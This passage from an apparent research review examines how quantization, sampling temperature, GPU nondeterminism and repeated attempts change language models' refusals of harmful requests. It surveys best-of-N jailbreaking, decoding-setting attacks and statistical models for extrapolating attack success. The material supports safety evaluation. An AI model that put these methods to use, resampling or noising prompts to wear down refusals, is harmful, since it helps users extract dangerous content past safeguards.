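| Kadadekar | Five of the six | AWQ | Refusals changed by up to 56.8 | Gemma 3 12B |
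| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Plain rounding | +4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AWQ | −3.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Plain rounding | +20.9, with 42% of answers incoherent | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 8B | GPTQ | +0.2 to +2.9 | Fine-tuned classifier |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | The same three | AWQ | −0.1 to +2.6 | Fine-tuned classifier |

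One reason is that four bits only limit each weight to 16 possible values. A format must also define how far apart those values are and how many weights share a scale. Plain rounding spaces the values evenly, but NF4, a common alternative, puts more of them near zero, where most weights lie. In the earlier rounding example, NF4 would turn the weight of 0.05 into about 0.064 instead of zero.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested NF4 on the same two Qwen3 models that Agnihotri and colleagues used. The share of harmful answers to 313 prompts fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in the 1.7B model and stayed at 4.8% in the 4B model. This contrasts with the 20.9-point rise under plain rounding, possibly because NF4 distorts the weights less. But the two teams also used different prompts and judges, and Agnihotri and colleagues placed worked examples before each request, so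 the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the format.

Tests of general ability show more clearly that the format matters, because they compare formats on the same model. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) compared two 4-bit floating-point formats on Llama 3.1 8B. The average task score was 61.3 with MXFP4 and 67.0 with NVFP4, which uses smaller groups of weights and more precise scales. The format also affects which additional steps help. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), mixing the values within blocks of 32 before rounding improved average accuracy by 1.17% with MXFP4 but reduced it by 0.45% with NVFP4.

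A quantization method can also work well on one model and harm another. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), AWQ cut the performance of Gemma 3 27B by around 20%, while GPTQ generally did less damage. Plain 4-bit rounding caused a large drop in Qwen3 32B, so quantization can harm large models too. The safety audits mostly cover models of up to eight billion parameters, but according to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods.

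Quantization methods also differ in how they use sample text. Plain rounding and NF4 need none, while GPTQ and AWQ use it to decide how to round. The variant of AQLM that Chen and colleagues tested also fine-tunes the model on examples, which makes their content far more important. A 4-bit Llama 2 7B complied with 18.5% of harmful prompts when the examples were ten ordinary conversations, and with 77.4% when they were ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The second figure mostly shows the effect of harmful fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about rounding. If an audit reports "4-bit Llama 2" without naming the method and the examples, readers can't tell which of these two models it tested.

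### Models supplied in low precision

Most audits start with a model that its developer intended to run at 16 bits. A developer can instead prepare and test a low-precision version before release, or include the rounding in training so that the model adapts to it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's own 16-bit, FP8 and 4-bit NVFP4 versions of Beam. They refused or redirected 88.9%, 89.7% and 88.5% of harmful requests, respectively, and answered 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless ones. The quantized versions therefore did not maintain their refusal rates by refusing harmless requests more often too. A 4-bit model can keep its average refusal rate, but these results come from the developer's own test suite, and the totals don't show how many individual prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

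OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with most of their weights already in MXFP4. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 56 jailbreak techniques and found both among the three safest, which it attributes to their built-in reasoning. A model can therefore strongly resist jailbreaks at about 4 bits. But OpenAI did not publish 16-bit originals, so nobody outside the company can measure how the lower precision affected the models' safety.

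## Repeated answers at different temperatures

Anyone who runs an open model can change its temperature from one answer to the next, whereas quantizing it produces a new set of weights. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues attacked models by changing only the temperature and two other decoding settings, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. For each harmful prompt, they drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful of the 392. Llama 2 13B Chat complied with 89% of the prompts by this measure, compared with 31% under GCG, a gradient-based attack.

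### One answer or the best of 392

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that GCG was used to sample only one answer per prompt, at the end of its search. If a model has a 1% chance of complying each time, the chance that it complies at least once in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of tries.

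To separate the two causes, they repeated the test on Llama 2 7B and 13B at temperatures up to 2, with 49 answers per prompt under every setting. The compliance rate for a single answer was near 20% and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one compliant answer among the 49 rose with temperature.

Looking at individual prompts explains both results. Under greedy decoding, the chance that a model complies with a given prompt is practically 0 or 1, so repeating the prompt rarely changes the outcome. At higher temperatures, the chance fell for many prompts but rose slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but even a small chance per try is often enough to produce at least one compliant answer in 49 tries. The decoding settings in the 2023 experiment therefore mostly exposed refusals that were likely but not certain,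 and collecting many answers raised the chance that at least one would comply.

Repeating a prompt unchanged can be nearly as effective as an elaborate jailbreak. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 160 prompts 50 times at temperature 2, it complied at least once for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 prompts were mild, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and the earlier study had measured 31% compliance on a single try.

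### How often the label changes

Larsen measured whether a model makes the same decision each time it gets the same request. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 plain harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. They answered every request at four temperatures, using five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) at each temperature, for 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as refusal, partial or compliance.

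The table shows the flip rate over the five answers at each temperature. The last column covers all temperatures.

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
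| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 82.9% |

More than half of the average increase in flip rate occurs between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so even sampling at a low temperature makes refusals noticeably less consistent. For Qwen 3, the flip rate hardly changes above 0.3.

Larsen also gives each prompt a stability index, the share of its answers that have the most common label:

$$S = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{N}$$

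A prompt that draws 15 refusals, 3 partial answers and 2 compliant ones has an index of 15/20, or 0.75, and Larsen counts any prompt below 0.8 as unstable. If the model complies all 20 times, the prompt scores 1, so the index measures consistency, not safety. Gemma 3 had the highest average index (0.965) and the lowest refusal rate, while Qwen 3 refused most often and tied for the lowest index (0.938).

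Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen found 112 by keyword, and 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time, perhaps because training gives them no clear rule about how much text they may reproduce. A flip on such a request is less alarming than one on a request for malware.

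Copyright, hacking and misinformation together contain about 132 unstable prompts, but no single model in Larsen's results has more than about 125. The category figures therefore probably combine several models, in which case some of the apparent instability is disagreement between models.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. Llama 3.1 70B, the second judge, labelled the answers from two of the models, and its 89.1% agreement with Claude looks high mainly because most answers were refusals. Two judges who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

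$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

Larsen calls this agreement substantial, but the judges agreed much less about compliance, the label that matters most. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as compliance, Llama labelled only 1,417 as compliance and 940 as refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the instability therefore comes from the labelling, but much of it remains without the disputed answers.

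### Why compliance can fall as instability rises

The average compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, where the flip rate was highest. To see how this can happen, suppose a hypothetical model at temperature 0 always complies with 5 of 100 prompts and always refuses the other 95. At temperature 1, it complies with those 5 only 40% of the time, but it also complies 5% of the time with 20 prompts it used to refuse. Average compliance falls from 5% to 3%. But if the model answers each prompt five times, about nine prompts get mixed labels, up from none, and the number with at least one compliant answer rises from five to about nine.

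Partial answers can have a similar effect. If an answer changes from full to partial compliance, the flip rate rises and the compliance rate falls, even though the model still gives some help. Counting partial answers as refusals reduces the overall flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the prompts that flipped moved only between partial answers and refusals.

Less coherent answers may also contribute to the drop, but it looks steep. Larsen's totals for the four models imply that compliance averaged about 7% at the three lower temperatures, compared with 3.0% at temperature 1. Other recent studies found no comparable drop between temperatures 0 and 1, so the size of this one needs confirmation.

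### Compliance at higher temperatures in other studies

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine models on 989 requests about financial misconduct. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had a small effect on single answers. Compliance rose by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points in eight models and fell by 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The researchers think random sampling may have made this small model's answers less coherent. Seven of the nine models already complied with at least 79% of requests at temperature 0, partly because a system prompt asked them to explain financial crimes without moral judgment. That left little room for an increase, but compliance rose by only 0.6 and 1.7 points in the two models with more room.

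Under jailbreaks, the effect of temperature depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on prompts from three attacks, based on 50 harmful requests. With an attack guided by the model's token probabilities, compliance rose from one request (2%) at temperature 0 to ten (20%) at temperature 1. With PAIR, an attack that rewrites the prompt, they saw no clear trend.

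This may be because sampling helps an attack that leaves the refusing token slightly more likely than the complying token, but not one that has already made the complying token more likely. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the model's temperature from 0 to 1 shifted the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that papers need not report this temperature, which seems too strong given shifts that large. They also mention an evaluation set of only ten prompts, where one changed outcome moves the success rate by 10 points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a consistent effect.

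The judge's temperature mattered more. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge labelled it harmful every time, up to ten times in a row. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced one attack's success rate from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. A noisy judge would produce such a drop without any change in the model, because an answer with a 90% chance of being flagged once has only a 35% chance of being flagged ten times in a row. The paper's introduction describes the 54-point change as an increase in single-verdict success, which contradicts the results.

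Some users set the temperature well above 1 to get more varied text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including some from 2026, at temperatures up to 2, with rules that exclude very unlikely tokens so that most of the text stayed coherent. Among prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of answers at temperature 2 were still refusals. With ten answers per prompt, though, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, depending on the model and test set.

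If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten answers. The actual shares are lower, which suggests the losses are concentrated in certain prompts. Incoherent answers explain part of the gap, because they count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. Some of the test prompts were harmless requests that the models had refused, and answering those is an improvement.

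In these studies, temperature has only small or inconsistent effects on single answers to requests without an optimised attack, at least up to temperature 1. It has a larger and more regular effect on the best of many answers, as Vega and colleagues also found when they sampled unchanged prompts 25 times. *Escaping Alignment* presents a model that predicts success at temperatures other than the one used to fit it.

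### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on how many requests it is processing. Servers usually process requests from several users in one batch, so other users' requests can change the last digits of the token scores.

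Rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy output also varies with the type and number of GPUs, and that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation in token probabilities.

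Commercial services can also give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at this setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

A model can word its answer differently and still make the same decision. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch size changes refusals at temperature 0. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of safety comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the other cases were refusals worded differently.

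In a larger test of 15 models, flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases from the small models on one GPU. The label changed in 22 of them with the standard software and in none with a version whose calculations don't depend on batch size, which is good evidence that rounding order caused those flips.

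Larsen's average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 is much higher. The studies aren't directly comparable, since Larsen used other models and counted a flip whenever five answers didn't all get the same one of three labels. But Kadadekar's manual review suggests that many of Larsen's flips at temperature 0 may also be changes of label without a real change in behaviour. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips occurred because Claude labelled identical answers differently.

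### A hundred answers to the same request

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer 50 harmful requests from AdvBench 100 times each, without changing the text. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods had found any compliance, but the results for 100 answers depended heavily on the method.

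| How they judged the answers | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | About 42% |

Some of the answers counted in the 100% figure were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The author read the answers informally and mostly agreed with Qwen3-30B about which requests had succeeded, which supports a figure nearer 50%. However, the author had no fixed criteria, and nobody validated Qwen3-30B as a judge for this task.

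Even the lower figures are striking for a model that had refused everything on the first try. If all 50 requests had the same chance of success, a rate of 50% over 100 answers would correspond to about 0.7% per answer, and a test with one answer per request would show no compliance about 71% of the time. The requests surely differed in difficulty, so 0.7% is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model can refuse every request in a single run and still often comply when someone keeps asking.

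### How many answers a safety test needs

A single-run test can mislabel a borderline prompt or miss a rare failure. Larsen's recommendations mainly address mislabeling. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often the majority label of a few answers matched the majority label of all five answers at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Match with one answer | Match with three answers |
|---|---|---|
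| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

For more than 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures such as 0.3, and five at 0.7 or 1. A test that mixes temperatures needs ten. Five answers agree perfectly with the reference set only because they are the whole set, so the experiment can't show whether five are enough at high temperatures. The experiment also covers only one model.

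Majority labels hide rare failures. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, the majority label is refusal. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that deterministic tests underestimate occasional dangerous answers.

In Larsen's data, at least one of the 20 answers complied for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For the median combination among those 454, a user would need about two tries to get compliance. Some of the excluded combinations may also have a chance of compliance, but one too low to show up in 20 answers.

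Rarer failures take more answers to catch. If answers are independent and the model complies with probability *p* each time, the chance that it never complies in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of compliance per answer | Missed with 1 answer | with 3 | with 5 | with 10 | with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
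| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | Almost 0% |

Three to ten answers are enough to estimate what a model usually does, but often too few to reveal a compliance rate of 5%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant answer to a given prompt, it takes 59 answers at that rate and 299 at a rate of 1%. The judge also produces more false positives with that many answers, so someone has to check the flagged answers before counting them as failures.

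## Statistical models of many attempts

If a model complies with a prompt with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one compliant answer is one minus the chance that every attempt fails, or 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This is enough for a single prompt, but a test set has many prompts with different values of *p*, and its *k*-attempt compliance rate is the average over all *n* of them:

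$$r_k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

### Why the spread across prompts matters

Two test sets can have the same average *p* and very different *k*-attempt rates. In the table, the average is 1% in both rows.

| Test set | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has *p* = 1% | 1% | 22% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One prompt in twenty has *p* = 20%, the rest have 0% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

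For a given average compliance rate, variation between prompts can only lower the share that draw at least one compliant answer over many attempts, because further attempts on a prompt that has already drawn one don't raise that share. This also explains how the 49-attempt rate could rise with temperature in the tests by Chouldechova and colleagues while the single-answer average stayed flat.

The effect reverses under the stricter rule of Monteuuis and colleagues, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed. The expected rate is then the average of *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which for two attempts is 0.01% for the even test set and 0.2% for the uneven one. A paper's "success over *k* attempts" is nearly impossible to interpret unless the paper states which rule it used.

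The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same *p*. Attempts meet this condition if each uses a freshly noised copy of the prompt, and *p* is then the average over possible copies. Several answers to the same copy are all affected by the same noise, so 100 answers to ten copies don't measure the same thing as 100 answers to 100 copies. Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt to earlier answers.

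### A power law in the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made the best-known measurements of how compliance grows with repeated random changes. The work first appeared in December 2024. With 10,000 changed copies of each request, GPT-4o complied at least once with 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%. The growth roughly followed a power law,

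$$-\ln r_k = c\,k^{-b}$$

where *c* and *b* are constants fitted to each language model. Every tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same number. With *c* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the values from which the team started its fits, the compliance rate would be 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. The fitted *b* was similar for many models, while *c* varied a lot.

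A power law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final rates. The measured curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened near the end because of the grading. People overturned some of the automatic judge's success verdicts after attempts on those prompts had stopped, so the prompts counted as failures even though further attempts might have succeeded.

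Hughes and colleagues also compared changed prompts with plain resampling at temperature 1. After 500 attempts, the changed prompts reached attack success rates of 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times the rate for unchanged prompts), 56% on GPT-4o (22 times) and 24% on Gemini Pro (3.5 times). Vega and colleagues found a much weaker advantage for noise over resampling, but they altered far less of each prompt.

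Temperature mattered less. With the changed prompts, using temperature 0 instead of 1 lowered the final rate by anywhere from 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini Pro). The team calls the difference surprisingly small, which fits the result for Claude 3 Opus better than the one for Gemini Pro.

When the team reran each successful copy 100 times at temperature 1, the copies succeeded only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. A search that stops at its first success tends to select copies that succeeded partly by luck, so an evaluator who saves one of these copies and replays it once may well see a refusal. The difficulty of the underlying request was more stable. Requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

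### Where the power law comes from

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to averaging over prompts. The power law seems odd at first because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of prompts that have drawn no compliant answer after *k* attempts is then

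$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

For each prompt, the probability that all *k* attempts fail falls exponentially with *k*, but the average across prompts falls only as 1/(*k* + 1), which is approximately a power law with *b* = 1 when *k* is large. The prompts with no success after *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and in this example their share shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*.

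More generally, if the density of prompts near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, the share of prompts without a compliant answer after *k* attempts falls as *k*<sup>−*b*</sup>. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a true power law for large *k* also requires a density of that form. The smaller *b* is, the larger the share of test prompts that almost never succeed.

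They checked this against the data from Hughes and colleagues and found the expected exponential decline on individual prompts. Only Llama 3 8B had departed from the power law, with compliance rising faster. It had complied with every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so its data contained no extremely hard prompts to slow the average.

It is less clear why test sets should have the right density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report neat patterns such as power laws. If so, *b* describes the test set as much as the language model, and swapping a few hard prompts for easy ones could change it.

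They suggest fitting the distribution of *p* first and calculating the curve from it, instead of fitting a line directly to the curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in *b* by about a factor of ten.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the same idea into an estimate that a safety team could use. They assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, *α* and *β*. The number of compliant answers in *n* attempts then follows a Beta-binomial distribution. The team chooses the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most probable. Averaging (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> over the fitted curve gives

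$$1 - r_k = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The approximation is for large *k*. Setting *α* = *β* = 1 gives the even spread from before, and the exact expression becomes 1/(*k* + 1).

The version that worked best starts from the measured rate after *n* attempts and uses only *α* to extend it:

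$$1 - r_k \approx (1 - r_n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 70% of prompts have drawn compliance after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the remaining 30% shrinks by a factor of 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or 2.5, over the next 900 attempts. The predicted rate is 88%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small *α* means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The method was tested on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two language models and two judges. Its predictions of the 1,000-attempt rate from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. The naive method puts each prompt's observed compliance rate *p* straight into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of attempts, so it predicts that a prompt with no compliant answer in 100 attempts will never get one.

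Some of the other attacks had almost reached 100% success, which makes prediction easy. The results for random text changes are a better guide for noise. Prediction errors are larger there than for the other attacks, averaging 2.8 points, while the naive method's errors average 19.0 points.

| Model | Judge | Measured after 1,000 attempts | Naive prediction | Beta-binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
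| GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | General language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General language model | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

The method doesn't need many prompts. Its average error across all the attacks was 1.7 points with 159 prompts, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. But the fitted values are specific to one combination of prompts, attack, language model and judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that the values may change if the prompts change.

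Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, where one attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each could use. They also changed how one attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole swing. Comparing two models at one attempt could mislead in the same way if one is very vulnerable on a few prompts and the other is slightly vulnerable on many.

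### A barrier for each prompt and each noised copy

A Beta curve summarises how often each prompt succeeds, but it does not include temperature. *Escaping Alignment*, by the physicist Marco Biroli, adds it using the theory of chemical reactions, in which molecules must get over an energy barrier to react and heat helps them do so. In this model, the barrier is between refusal and compliance.

Each prompt has a fixed barrier *a*, which stays the same for every copy and every temperature. Each noised copy then gets a random barrier *h*, which can be low if the noise happens to weaken the refusal. Temperature acts only on *h*. The chance that one answer to this copy is compliant is

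$$p = e^{-a - h/T}$$

capped at 1. A copy with *a* = 2 and *h* = 1, for example, draws compliance 5.0% of the time at *T* = 1 and 1.8% at *T* = 0.5.

Biroli assumes that *h* follows an exponential distribution, so low barriers are common and high ones increasingly rare. If its mean for a given prompt is *m*, the average chance of compliance over all possible noised copies is

$$\bar p = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}\,e^{-h/m}\,e^{-a-h/T}\,dh = e^{-a}\,\frac{T}{T+m}$$

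Prompts differ in both *a* and *m*. Biroli assumes that *a* and the logarithm of *m* are normally distributed across prompts, and so describes a language model's behaviour with five numbers: two means, two spreads and a correlation.

The next table shows the formula's results for two language models, using their fitted values. The results are for a typical prompt, with *a* and *m* at the centre of their distributions.

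| Model | Fixed barrier *a* | Mean random barrier *m* | Compliance at *T* = 1 | Compliance at *T* = 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 7.17 | 7.6% | 4.1% | 1.9 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.40 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 1.3 times |

Llama's resistance depends more on temperature than Gemma's because almost all of it comes from the random barrier, while Gemma's comes mostly from the fixed one. By this formula, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 divides the average by (2*m* + 1)/(*m* + 1), which is always less than 2. The effect on a single copy can be far larger, but most of the compliance comes from copies with low barriers, for which *h*/*T* stays small at either temperature.

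These reductions are predictions, since Biroli varied the temperature only on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They also don't extend to greedy decoding. As *T* approaches zero, compliance under the formula falls to zero for every copy with a barrier above zero. But in Vega and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 14% of the unchanged prompts under greedy decoding. The barrier model cannot represent a copy for which compliance is already the most likely answer.

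### Predicting other temperatures

Biroli fitted the barriers for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperature 1 and then predicted its behaviour at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 prompts. If a copy complies with probability *p*(1) at temperature 1, the model gives

$$p(T) = e^{-a(1-1/T)}\,p(1)^{1/T}$$

The comparison was with a simpler rule in which temperature acts on the whole barrier, so that *p*(*T*) = *p*(1)<sup>1/*T*</sup>. Take a copy with *p*(1) = 5% and *a* = 1.81, the fitted mean for this language model. The two rules then predict the following:

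| Temperature | Whole barrier depends on temperature | Only the random barrier does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 7.4% |

The simpler rule exaggerated the effect of temperature in both directions, and keeping *a* fixed reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. When Biroli refitted the barriers at each temperature, the typical *a* and *m* also stayed roughly constant, as they should if the split is right. This supports the idea that part of the resistance doesn't depend on temperature, at least in one small language model. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the simpler rule was easy to beat and the runs reused the same noised copies at every temperature.

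### Predicting more attempts, and the dispute over the power law

The five numbers also describe repeated attempts well. With up to 100 copies of each prompt and up to 100 answers per copy, they reproduced the compliance rates for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 prompts, 800 in all, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

In a harder test, Biroli fitted the barrier model to 100 copies of each prompt and predicted the results of a separate run with 10,000 copies. The table shows the typical factor by which each method over- or underestimated the share of prompts that had not yet produced a compliant answer, with 1 being a perfect prediction. Granite Guardian and HarmBench are two automatic judges.

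| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta-binomial | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The barrier model performs best in every row. Its advantage matters more for estimating how many prompts the language model reliably refuses than for estimating the compliance rate. If 1% of prompts are still refused, an estimate of 2% lowers the estimated compliance rate by one percentage point but doubles the estimated number of reliably refused prompts.

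Biroli argues that the power law fails because there is no fixed exponent. In the barrier model, the average *p* is roughly log-normal across prompts, so extremely hard prompts are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent *b* gradually rises with the number of attempts. For the 7B model, with HarmBench as the judge, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. The barrier model gave 0.13 and 0.63, while the power law fitted to the first 100 attempts stayed between 0.13 and 0.28. This comparison is the cleanest evidence in the dispute because no single prompt dominated the failures in this range.

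This doesn't contradict the proof by Schaeffer and colleagues, which shows what the distribution must look like if the power law holds. The disagreement is about the hardest prompts, which a limited number of attempts measures least accurately. Even if the power law isn't the true law, Hughes and colleagues used it to extrapolate tenfold and came within a few points.

A related argument concerns what happens after very many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found slow, power-law growth for plain harmful requests but much faster growth under optimised attacks. They describe both with

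$$1 - r_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponential factor appears when even the hardest prompts have some minimum chance of compliance on each attempt. If that minimum is 1%, then *e*<sup>−*μk*</sup> is 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. In their account, a strong attack creates such a minimum, while a weak one leaves some prompts with almost no chance of compliance.

Biroli thinks the exponential can come from using too few prompts. Any finite test set has a hardest prompt, and once the model has complied with all the others, the remaining failures must fall exponentially at that prompt's own rate. In the 3B data with Granite Guardian, this happened after roughly 100 attempts, and later when Biroli used larger subsets of the prompts. This is a good reason to distrust an exponential at the end of a curve, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because their exponential growth came from optimised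 attacks and Biroli tested only random noise.

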